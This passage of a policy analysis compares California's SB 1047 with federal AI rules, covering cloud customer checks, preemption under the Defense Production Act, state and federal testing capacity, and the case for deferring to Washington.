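Suppose a German firm rents that cluster from an American cloud company, signing the contract and starting to train on 1 March. The federal rule would have required the company to verify the firm's identity before opening the account, and the company could have used the same details for California's customer check. By 16 March it would have had to tell BIS who the customer was, how many operations the run would use, when it would start and finish, and which chips it used. It would also have had to describe the customer's security practices and any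 theft of model weights or source code in the previous four years. If BIS had asked further questions that day, the answers would have been due on 31 March, three days before the end of a 33-day run.

California would have received no information unless its attorney general asked for it. If the company had ignored both governments' requirements, California could have sought a $50,000 penalty for a first violation, while the federal maximum would have been about $317 million, twice the value of the rental. But California would not have had to show harm or an imminent threat to public safety, as it would to seek a percentage of the training cost from a developer.

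BIS also anticipated less obvious arrangements. In one example, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own computing power. The American company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a model covered by the rule.

If the customer were an American start-up, the federal cloud rule would have stopped applying once the provider established that the company and all its beneficial owners were "US persons". The term includes anyone located in the United States, so a German founder living in San Francisco would have qualified. If the same founder lived in Berlin and owned 30% of the company, the identity checks would have applied. Without those checks, BIS would have had to learn of a training run from the start-up's own quarterly notice. SB 1047 would have complemented the federal rule here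 by requiring the operator to run the full set of checks wherever the founder lived.

In the third case, a lab trains on its own cluster, so it has no customer and neither set of checks applies. The lab would still have had to report the cluster to BIS under the Defense Production Act, and SB 1047 would have required it, as a developer, to be able to shut its model down. But no outside company would have held records that officials could compare with the lab's account. If the lab had rented spare capacity to another company for long enough to train a covered model, it would have become an operator with a customer to check.

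### Objections and replies

Commerce had asked for views on customer checks in September 2021, long before the AI provisions, and received 21 comments, many of them about cost. In its 2024 proposal, BIS estimated that the rule would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The upper figure assumed that the rule might affect all of the roughly 1,800 US firms that resell telecommunications services, although BIS thought most did not resell cloud computing. To address the concern about cost, the proposal let each provider design checks to suit its own business. It also offered providers with a good programme for preventing abuse an exemption from the identity checks, though not from the training reports.

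The objection about cost applied much less to Section 22604, which would have covered only a small number of operators and their largest customers. The cost of identifying a customer who is about to spend $100 million is trivial. Another complaint from 2021, that malicious hackers would get around identity checks, also applied much less. A hacker might well use a stolen credit card to rent one server under a false name, but would find it far harder to rent 100,000 chips that way.

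Privacy was a stronger concern, because the internet addresses and access times of a customer's engineers show when, and often where, particular people worked. SB 1047 would have required operators to keep these records for seven years. The bill partly addressed the concern by letting operators require corporate contact details instead of information identifying an individual. BIS decided not to collect national identification numbers, which it considered unnecessary, and required providers to protect their records, for example by encrypting them. Some commenters had raised European and Californian privacy law. BIS answered, in little detail, that such laws either did not protect the information or had exceptions for it.

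The two sets of privacy rules might have conflicted. BIS asked whether it should require providers to follow standards for securely deleting data on accounts that only US persons owned and used. If BIS had required deletion, a provider might have had to erase records that California required it to keep about an American start-up.

Some commenters feared that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies if Commerce could ban accounts. BIS responded by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to consider the competitive harm to US providers before imposing a ban. The concern has some merit, since a foreign firm might not want to depend on a provider that the US government could order to drop it. It applies less to section 22604, which treated American and foreign customers alike.

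The objection most relevant to SB 1047 is duplication. A cloud company with a large foreign customer would have had to satisfy two governments, and the bill did not let federal compliance count towards the state's requirements. But the lists were nearly identical, and keeping records for seven years would normally also have satisfied the federal two-year minimum. California could have removed most of the remaining overlap by exempting customers whom a provider had already verified under a final federal rule. No such rule existed when the legislature voted in August 2024, four months after BIS stopped taking comments on its proposal. Customer checks were also hardly new to American business. *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, a summary of the federal proposal by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that similar requirements already exist in other industries.

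### The cloud rule after 2024

Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers. It left in place Executive Order 13984, the original basis for the basic identity checks. But BIS had not finished the rule. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, still described the rule as proposed.

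Commerce has since used export controls to restrict who can rent advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule, effective 19 November 2026, meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already serving such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

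The new threshold is far lower than the 2023 one. The rule sets it at 12 million in "total processing performance", which is the chips' speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, that is about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, or roughly 750 H100s. A cluster that size would need more than four years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, so the rule covers much more than frontier training.

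Data centre operators will have to find out who owns their customers, as the 2024 proposal would have required. Under that proposal, Washington would have learned about a foreign firm's training run and normally let it continue, whereas the new rule can stop the firm from getting the computing power at all. Section 22604 would have covered both the German firm and the American start-up, but the new rule would cover each of them only if its ultimate parent were in a listed country.

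## Whether the state and federal rules could conflict in law

Where SB 1047 and the federal order overlapped, a company could usually have complied with both by completing separate paperwork for each. Under the doctrine of preemption, a court would have refused to enforce any part of the bill that conflicted with federal law, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. A developer could also have argued that the bill regulated commerce outside California, or compelled speech by requiring published protocols, but neither objection depended on the order.

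### Three kinds of preemption

In express preemption, Congress explicitly displaces state law, for example by forbidding states to impose requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes two other kinds, which courts infer from a federal law's structure and purpose. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states cannot add their own rules, as with nuclear safety. Conflict preemption applies where a company cannot obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

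The Supreme Court has sometimes found it "impossible" for a company to obey both state and federal law even though the company could have avoided the conflict by not selling its product. California therefore could not have answered every claim of conflict by saying that a developer was free not to release its model.

In all three kinds of preemption, Congress's purpose decides whether federal law displaces state law. The Court has often presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional power over health and safety unless it makes that purpose clear. It has applied this presumption inconsistently, and less readily in areas with a long federal presence, such as shipping. SB 1047 was a public safety law, so the presumption would have helped California, though federal lawyers could have replied that national defence is a federal responsibility.

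Express preemption does not apply, because nothing in the Defense Production Act bars states from regulating the safety of AI models. Field preemption is also implausible, because the federal scheme would have collected reports without setting any safety standard. If a survey under section 705 were enough to preempt state law, every shipyard or chip plant that BIS surveyed would be exempt from its state's safety laws.

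Only conflict preemption remains, and it could have arisen in few ways. A company cannot obey two laws when one requires what the other forbids. BIS only required companies to report, which SB 1047 would not have prevented. The bill also never required a developer to release a model, so a federal order restricting a release, like the one against Anthropic in June 2026, could not have conflicted with it.

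### What an executive order can displace

An executive order can override state law only through a power that a statute or the Constitution gives the president. Executive Order 14110's power over developers came from the Defense Production Act's authority to demand information. That authority could have displaced a state law that forbade companies to answer BIS, but it gave Biden no general power to decide which AI laws states could pass. Later presidential attempts to override state AI laws raise the same problem. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports EPIC's argument that the administration lacks the power to do so.

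A final regulation can preempt state law if it is within the agency's authority, but a proposed rule is not binding. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, companies could still legally ignore the quarterly dates in BIS's proposal. The January survey was mandatory, but California's bill did not interfere with it. The AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary and could not have preempted a state law.

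BIS also disclaimed any intention of displacing state law. Its Federal Register proposal stated that the changes "do not contain policies with federalism implications" as Executive Order 13132 defines them. That 1999 order tells agencies to consult state officials about rules that would substantially affect the states or their relationship with the federal government. Agencies routinely include such statements, and BIS may not have been thinking of California. But it published this one two weeks after the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made it awkward for the government to argue later that the rule preempted the bill.

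A developer's best general argument would have been that the bill obstructed federal goals, but that argument is weak. BIS wrote that the government must be ready to ensure that the defence industry can get dual-use foundation models, and California's release ban might have kept a model from an aircraft manufacturer that wanted to build it into a missile system. However, BIS was still collecting information to decide whether to act, and it also wanted models to be safe and reliable, which was the bill's aim too.

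### The bill's own clauses

The California Legislature wrote three clauses into SB 1047 about its relationship with federal law.

Section 22609 made the bill inapplicable "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This mostly restated the Constitution, under which federal law can preempt a state law whether or not the state law includes such a clause. The words "to the extent" had practical value because they would have supported keeping the rest of the bill in force if part of it were preempted. If a court had found that federal law displaced the shutdown requirement, for example, the testing and audit requirements could have remained. The clause gave developers little guidance in advance because it did not identify which duties might be preempted.

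Section 22608 made the bill's duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a developer would have had to file with both governments. The clause was already in the March 2024 version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Together, the two sections would have required a developer to obey both governments until federal law made that impossible or otherwise displaced the state duty.

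Section 22603(j) suspended the main safety duties for a product or service to the extent that they would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal entity. The exception covered only the use that was the subject of the contract, so a developer that sold the same model to the public would have owed every duty for the public version. It also left the bill's whistleblower protections and customer checks in place.

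The bill did not regulate federal agencies themselves. Its duties applied to a "person", which it defined to include companies and other nongovernmental groups, so it would not have covered a national laboratory that trained its own model.

### Red-team results that BIS already holds

A developer might send BIS its red-team test results and ask for confidential treatment, and California's attorney general might then ask the developer for the same results. The Defense Production Act's confidentiality rule, section 705(d), covers information "obtained under this section". "Any person" who wilfully breaks the rule commits a crime, so a cautious lawyer might worry about the developer giving the results to the state.

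The federal confidentiality rule probably would not have stopped a developer from sending California its own test results. The rule protects information the government obtains from a company, so BIS could not have sent California its file, but the developer's copy came from its own tests. Similarly, a taxpayer can show a tax return to a mortgage lender even though the tax office must keep it secret.

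State law might have given the developer a better reason to refuse to hand over its detailed test records. The attorney general could have demanded the full safety protocol and audit report but not those records, and might have had to sue for them.

The bill would not have forced the developer to publish what BIS had to keep secret. The developer could have redacted information that was confidential under federal law, and the protocols and audit reports it gave the attorney general would have been exempt from California's public records law. Classified results would have been different, because federal secrecy law can bind the company as well as the government. Section 22609 would have excused the developer from any disclosure to the state that federal secrecy law prohibited.

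### Section 707 and its reach

Under section 707 of the Act (50 U.S.C. § 4557), nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for an act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A developer might have hoped to use this as a defense against a state lawsuit.

Courts have seldom interpreted section 707. *Defending the Producers* (Class and Greenspoon, 2020) reviews the main cases. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the airline sued the manufacturer for delivering aircraft late. The manufacturer had put military orders first during the Vietnam War, and the court held that section 707 gave it a defence, even where the government had used informal pressure instead of formal orders.

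Whether section 707 also protects companies from injury claims is unsettled. Veterans sued the manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the US military sprayed in Vietnam, and in 1984 a district court doubted that the section would protect the companies. It reasoned that Congress would have been explicit about so large a change to injury law. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused to make the government reimburse a manufacturer for settling those claims, because the section provides "immunity, not indemnity". The Court left open whether the immunity extends beyond contracts. Class and Greenspoon, who defend manufacturers in such cases, argue that it should, because the text does not limit it to contracts.

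The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order on the Food Supply Chain and the Defense Production Act* (2020) says that the section does not provide blanket immunity. A federal appeals court rejected one company's claim that making Agent Orange under the Act freed it from the cost of cleaning up toxic waste. Whether an action "results" from compliance depends on the facts of each case.

Under BIS's reporting scheme, section 707 would have given developers very little protection. If an outside testing firm had sued a developer for sending the firm's findings to BIS in breach of a confidentiality agreement, the section would have been a good defence. But filing a report would not have protected a developer from liability for releasing a dangerous model, because the federal scheme did not require the release.

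A 2020 dispute over meatpacking came closer to a clash between the Defense Production Act and a state's safety powers. Trump invoked the Act to keep plants running during the COVID-19 pandemic while some local authorities wanted them closed. The lawyer John Dillard told Agri-Pulse it was unclear whether the Act could preempt a state or local health order, and the health law scholar Lawrence Gostin thought courts might reach a split decision, according to Roll Call's *Trump order on meatpackers raises questions about its effect* (2020). Trump's order did not itself require any plant to stay open. The Agriculture Department said it would work with the plants and then with state and local officials, which put off the legal question.

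### A defence contract that rules out a shutdown

A more direct clash could arise if the Pentagon hired a developer to run a model for missile defence and the contract banned any remote off switch, since an enemy might find it. SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

If the military had run its own copy on its own computers, there would have been no conflict, because the shutdown duty covered only models that the developer controlled. If the developer had run the system, a conflict would have depended on the contract's wording. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down but did not specify when they had to do so. A contract that let the developer build a switch but forbade its use without military consent would therefore probably have been compatible with the bill. A contract that prohibited the switch altogether would have conflicted with it,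 and section 22603(j) would then have lifted the state shutdown duty for that service. The developer would still have had to test the model and write a protocol.

Federal law might have had a similar effect without the clause. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine pilot who drowned after a crash sued the helicopter's maker over an escape hatch that opened outward and would not move against the water. The Supreme Court held that federal interests in military procurement can displace such state claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. SB 1047's exception did not require such a warning, so it was easier to use in that respect.

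### An order to supply a withheld model

The hardest case is a federal order to supply a model that the bill forbade the developer to release. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president direct where goods and services go and require companies to accept contracts. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to allow its models to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, finds that the president can clearly put government orders for existing products first, but that it is disputed whether the president can demand a product a company does not make. Commerce Department rules let a company reject an order for "an item not supplied" unless the department directs otherwise. A model that its developer has withheld from everyone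 might fit that description.

If a valid federal order had compelled a developer to do something SB 1047 prohibited, the developer could not have obeyed both governments, and wilfully refusing the order would have been a federal crime. But the bill's own exceptions would usually have resolved the conflict. Section 22603(j) covered contracts with federal entities, including a compelled contract with the Pentagon, and the bill's ban exempted uses related exclusively to complying with federal law. Section 707 of the Defense Production Act would also have protected the developer from state penalties, even if a court had later struck down the order.

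Rozenshtein distinguishes a demand for Claude, Anthropic's model, without its contractual restrictions from a demand that Anthropic retrain it to remove its safeguards. The first demand would leave the model unchanged. Retraining it would come closer to conflicting with SB 1047, which required reasonable safeguards against critical harm, but the bill's exception for federal contracts would probably have covered that too.

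The exception would not have protected a developer that the president ordered to supply a dangerous model to private companies, such as power utilities, because there would have been no federal contract and the utilities' use would have been commercial. The developer would have had to rely on preemption, which requires a valid order, or on section 707, whose scope is unsettled. This was the only true conflict that the bill's specific exceptions did not resolve, although under section 22609 the state ban would not have applied if the federal order was lawful.

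This conflict was also unlikely. Rozenshtein notes that presidents have barely used the power to allocate goods since the Korean War. Even the threat against Anthropic concerned a model already on sale, which the government wanted for its own use. After Anthropic refused, the government turned to an official designation against the company, according to Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026). Neither Biden's order nor BIS's proposed rule involved any power to make a developer supply a model, so in September 2024 the conflict would have required a new and much more coercive federal order.

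## The technical capacity of California and of the federal institute

Even if every duty in SB 1047 had survived in court, California would have needed officials able to spot what was missing from a developer's safety protocol, much as BIS needed staff able to judge the answers to its survey. OpenAI argued that the country had too few people with these skills to staff both governments.

### What a government needs

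Technical capacity here means skilled staff, money, computing power, access to models, access to classified knowledge, and legal power to compel companies. To find out whether a new model can break into a power grid's control systems, for example, officials need people who can design the test, a budget to keep those people, and machines to run the test on. They also need the model itself, preferably without its safeguards, and knowledge of the weaknesses in real grids, much of which is secret. If the developer refuses to cooperate, they need a law that requires it to.

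A state can fill some gaps in capacity by renting computing power and hiring consultants, but it cannot buy a security clearance or a legal power. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute had testers but no right to see any model. The final version of SB 1047 would have given California a right to documents, with very few staff to review them.

### From a division to a board

Legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between 20 March and 22 August 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. The March version put a Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology. That was an odd place for it, since the department oversees the state government's own computer systems, which has little to do with judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

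Before training began, a developer would have had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could reasonably rule out the model having a hazardous capability, even after others had modified it. A developer that made one would have sworn to it under penalty of perjury and sent the division its reasons. The division's staff would then have been checking predictions about a model that did not yet exist, which is harder than checking test results.

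The California Senate Judiciary Committee's list of the division's other jobs included issuing safety standards, accrediting outside assessors, publishing anonymised incident reports and advising the attorney general on violations. The division would also have run confidential meetings where developers could compare safety practices without breaking antitrust law, and drafted jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model. Developers would have had to follow its guidance as well as NIST's, so a new office with no staff would have written binding rules for the largest AI companies. The committee's list did not require the division to test models itself.

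By June the bill had moved the division from the Department of Technology to its parent, the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed one member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and legislative leaders would have appointed the other two. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a division with more power than in the March version. From 2027 it would have reset the compute thresholds, and from 2028 developers would have needed a certificate from an auditor accredited by the division before releasing a covered model. The division would also have advised on which AI incidents were likely to amount to a state of emergency.

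The division could have charged fees to cover its reasonable costs, including a fee for each certificate a developer filed. This would have made it much less dependent on the annual state budget. If the division had cost $5 million a year and 15 companies had split that equally, each would have paid about $333,000, a third of one per cent of the $100 million in computing costs that made a model subject to the bill.

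The August amendments removed the division. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that some of the division's functions went to the Government Operations Agency, while enforcement stayed with the attorney general. A board enlarged to nine members, with seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, would have approved the agency's rules.

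The board would have brought expertise to rule-making, but it would have approved regulations only once a year. With the division gone, no state office would have had the main job of reading protocols week to week. Wiener presented the amendments as an answer to the industry's core concerns, and they did answer those of companies that feared a new regulator. They would also have made the state more dependent on private auditors and on guidance from Washington.

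### What it might have cost

The Senate and Assembly appropriations committees, which estimate what bills will cost the state, analysed SB 1047 in May and on 5 August 2024. The Legislature dropped the division two weeks after the second analysis, so neither committee estimated the cost of the final arrangement. The best guide to that cost is SB 53, which also relies on the attorney general.

In August 2025 the California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis estimated that the bill would cost the state Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, about $2 million a year for outside consultants and eight staff: attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. Governor Newsom's proposed budget for 2026–27 kept the eight posts. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) shows how they compare with other requests from the Department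 of Justice and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

| Office | Work | Posts | Cost in 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | Enforce SB 53 | 8 | $2.2 million |
| Department of Justice | Enforce the California AI Transparency Act | 4 | $1.2 million |
| Department of Justice | Pursue illegal online gambling | 3 | $1.1 million |
| Office of Emergency Services | Receive reports under SB 53 | 2 | $618,000 |
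| Office of Emergency Services | Write a guide to AI and cybersecurity | 2 | $717,000 |
| Office of Emergency Services | Help local governments plan for pets in evacuations | 3 | $668,000 |

SB 1047 would probably have cost more than SB 53, because the attorney general would also have received yearly statements of compliance and could have demanded full protocols and audit reports. Even twice the staff would have been 20 people in two offices with about 8,000 posts combined.

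In its gambling request, the department expects two lawyers, a secretary and outside experts to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At the same ratio, the SB 53 team could handle two to four cases if half of its posts went to lawyers. A lawsuit against a frontier developer would probably be harder than one against a betting site. It could also outlast the model in dispute, although a judge could order temporary measures much sooner.

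### The institute in 2024

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within NIST in the weeks after Biden signed Executive Order 14110. In March 2024 Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million, a tenth of the minimum computing cost for a model to be covered by SB 1047. At $300,000 per position, roughly the average from the SB 53 figures for the two state offices, $10 million would pay for 33 people and no other expenses. Biden's next budget requested nearly five times as much, but Congress did not provide it.

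The institute made this money go further by drawing on the expertise of other organizations. It was part of an agency with a century of experience in measurement, and it ran its first tests jointly with its British counterpart. It also recruited experts such as Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who had led research at OpenAI on training models to follow human preferences.

In November 2024 the institute formed a taskforce on AI and national security with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons. The institute, which had a few dozen staff, could therefore ask a weapons scientist whether a model's answer about plutonium was correct and dangerous. California could not have hired such a scientist for this work, because the federal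 government controls access to the classified knowledge it requires.

California had some access to federal secrets. Its Office of Emergency Services oversees the State Threat Assessment System, through which state and federal officials share intelligence about terrorism and other threats. But the federal government chooses what to share through such channels, and a state official could not have used them to demand the results of a model test.

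### Cuts and a new name

The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order. The same month, news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of employees still on probation. The institute was about a year old, so many of its staff were on probation. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on national security risks and foreign models. In September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

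Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a state with enough skilled people and rented chips could have run much the same tests. The closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are different because the centre has testing agreements with those companies and California has none.

Federal testing became more secretive in the summer of 2026, when the centre had to pause its public reports. A state learns almost nothing from a federal tester that keeps its methods and results secret. SB 1047 tied the state's guidance to the institute's and set up no state laboratory that could have taken over if the institute stopped publishing. With the National Security Agency involved, federal capacity may well be greater in 2026 than it was in 2024, but the share of it that California could use has shrunk.

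### Whether California would have drained federal expertise

In August 2024 OpenAI warned that states competing with the federal government for "scarce talent and resources" would dilute the government's already limited expertise. The premise is sound, because few people can design a convincing test of whether a model helps with bioweapons, and by May 2024 the institute was recruiting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a California regulator would naturally have looked too.

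The number and type of jobs weaken the conclusion. Most of the people the Department of Justice wanted to hire for SB 53 were lawyers, analysts and administrators in its consumer protection section, and the federal institute would not have competed for many of them. The June version of SB 1047 would have needed more specialists for a division that accredited auditors and set thresholds, but the Legislature removed that division two days before OpenAI wrote its letter. OpenAI still objected to the board, but most of its nine members would presumably have kept their other jobs.

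The institute competed for staff mainly with AI companies such as OpenAI, which pay far more than any government. Job moves among the contributors to one Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 illustrate this market on a small scale. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) had 13 writers and five advisers. By the time it appeared, one writer had gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, another had joined Anthropic and one adviser had joined OpenAI.

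People also move from federal to state work without weakening the federal government. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former senior adviser to the AI Safety Institute, advised California on its AI safety recommendations in the autumn of 2026. The worst threat to the institute's staff came from the federal government. If a state division had existed in February 2025, it could have hired experts who were leaving NIST and kept them in public service.

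OpenAI's argument becomes stronger as more states pass laws. If a dozen states each hired five model testers, those 60 people would outnumber the staff that $10 million could support, and they would repeat one another's work. States could avoid much of this by sharing testers or accepting one another's findings. But California already competes for technical staff for other reasons. SC Media's *California launches AI cybersecurity initiative amid growing threats* (2026) reports that Newsom ordered every state agency in August 2026 to appoint an AI cybersecurity officer. That order probably means more technical hiring than SB 1047 would have needed.

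### Auditors as borrowed capacity

SB 1047's audits would have created more demand for experts than its state jobs. If all 15 companies in BIS's highest estimate had needed a yearly audit by five specialists working for three months, the audits would have occupied about 19 people full time, drawn from the same small group of evaluators that the federal institute recruited from. This is a better argument about talent than the one in OpenAI's letter.

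The developers would have paid for the audits, and steady paid work attracts people to a profession. Over several years this would probably have increased the supply of evaluators, some of whom the federal institute could later have hired. In the first year or two, however, the audits would have made a shortage of evaluators worse.

Relying on auditors does not remove the need for skilled officials. An official who cannot judge the quality of a model test cannot easily judge an auditor, and developers have reason to hire lenient ones. The June version of the bill addressed this by having the division accredit auditors, while the final version relied on the Government Operations Agency's rules and the threat of a lawsuit.

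California returned to accreditation in September 2026, when Newsom signed one law creating a system for certifying "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI models for safety, and another regulating AI auditors. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish the first stage of its separate work on auditors by 1 December 2027. The agency therefore has the job the division would have had, two to three years later and with far more capable models to assess.

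California has no public computing cluster. SB 1047 would have started work on one, CalCompute, mainly to study how to deploy large models safely. The consultants planning it would also have assessed whether it helped keep technology experts in public jobs. That was a sensible response to the worry about scarce talent, because researchers tend to go where they can get computing power. California later revived the idea, but the cluster is still being planned. A state agency's proposed framework for it is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*.

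### The Office of Emergency Services

Under SB 53, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to fires, earthquakes and other disasters. The August 2025 estimate was based on the Department of Justice setting up the reporting system. Late amendments then moved the work to the emergency office, and no new estimate was made. The office's two posts first appeared in the governor's budget in January 2026.

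The section of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces asks for little in an incident report:

- the date of the incident
- why it counts as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it involved the company's internal use of a model

Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. SB 1047 did not require a separate report on this, and the summaries matter more as companies use unreleased models to write their own software.

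Two people can handle a modest number of such reports. If 30 arrived in a year, they could together spend about 120 hours on each, provided they did nothing else. That is enough time to read a report closely and question the company, but hardly enough to reconstruct what an AI agent did on other companies' servers. Newsom's September order mentioned that hacking by AI agents had in some cases gone undetected for months. An investigator would need the developer's logs and probably the model, and the report doesn't have to include either.

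The office is much better at responding to an emergency than at investigating a model. It oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which now has an AI cyber defence programme, and it already works with local governments and other agencies in every kind of disaster. If a developer reported that a model had gained access to a water company's systems, the office could help to warn other utilities. SB 1047, though the stronger law, would have sent the report to the attorney general, who could have sued but has no comparable network for emergencies.

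The Office of Emergency Services has a less reassuring record with complicated technology. It expected to finish a new digital system for 911 calls by 2022, for $132 million over five years. The state has spent $456.6 million on the system since 2019, and the office paused the work in late 2024 after dispatch centres reported lost and misrouted calls. It now expects to finish in 2030. Replacing a telephone network is different from reading incident reports, but officials who one day have to buy AI monitoring tools will face some of the same problems with suppliers.

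Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check what they say. In their view, how the state sorts incident reports is one of the early choices that will shape its oversight for years. They conclude that California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state currently has two posts for reports and no access to models, which limits its ability to check what companies say.

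### Power without information

The next proposals would require far more of the state. In November 2026 the Government Operations Agency recommended that California set baseline standards for all AI developers, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and gain the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These are recommendations, but Kuang reported that they could shape a special legislative session, which Newsom has raised as a possibility.

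Officials with the power to shut down a model need to be able to judge it within hours. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which could consult federal testers and intelligence agencies, cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models over a flaw the company considered minor. A state official with a four-item report and no copy of the model would be more likely to get such a decision wrong, by shutting down a harmless service or waiting too long.

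Newsom's September order asked the agency to consider placing verification organisations inside the largest labs, which would help more than adding a dozen staff in Sacramento. People on site could examine the model and its logs on the day of an incident and tell the state what they found. The organisations would have to be independent enough to report bad news about a company they work in every day, and the agency has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for choosing them.

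## The argument that California should defer to Washington

In August 2024, as SB 1047 approached its last votes, OpenAI and several members of Congress argued that California should leave the regulation of frontier models to the federal government. OpenAI's warning about scarce experts was part of this argument. Biden's order did not prevent the state from regulating these models, and the courts would probably have allowed it to.

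### Who asked

Zoe Lofgren, a San Jose congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said she rarely commented on state bills, but she asked the legislature to set SB 1047 aside for further study. She argued that the science of AI safety was too young, that the bill concentrated on hypothetical disasters, and that it would discourage companies from releasing open models. She did not yet argue that the subject should be left to the federal government.

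On 15 August Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*. They admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on state legislation, as Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi then called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

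The most direct request for deference came on 19 August, when Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the California Assembly. They said they had often defended California's laws against federal preemption, including its privacy laws and its exemptions under the Clean Air Act. But they argued that states should "defer to the federal legislative efforts" when the federal interest is substantial enough, as they thought it was for SB 1047. Two days later, OpenAI told Wiener that frontier model regulation had to be "shaped and implemented at the federal level".

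None of these people held office in the executive branch. Lofgren and Eshoo mentioned that their committee's staff consulted government bodies, but neither they nor OpenAI attributed a view of the bill to any federal agency or official. Lofgren came closest when she cited a July 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor models with openly available weights but not to restrict them yet. That advice concerned open models in general and was not an official position on SB 1047.

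### The argument in full

No single letter contained the whole argument. Put together, it had five premises:

1. The worst risks of frontier AI are national and international.
2. Federal agencies have the expertise to manage them.
3. The science of testing was immature, and NIST had not finished its guidance.
4. Separate state and federal regimes would fragment policy.
5. Federal action was on its way.

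The conclusion depends most on the claim about federal action. A state loses little by waiting if Congress is about to pass a law, but otherwise deferring means having no binding safety rules, however strong the other four premises are.

### Risks that cross state lines

OpenAI wrote that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks affect national security, and that the Biden administration had already joined several international agreements on AI safety. Lofgren and Eshoo added that only the federal government could negotiate with other countries and check that they kept their promises. They also thought a state law would be easy to avoid, since a developer could release an open model in another state and Californians could download it.

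Wiener had answered part of this in his reply to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). The bill's duties applied to developers that did business in California, wherever they had their headquarters or trained their models. A company could not have escaped them by moving to Texas unless it also gave up its Californian customers. The reply does not cover a foreign lab that does no business in the state but puts its weights online. Washington has better tools for that case, including diplomacy and export controls, although it too would struggle to stop people downloading the weights.

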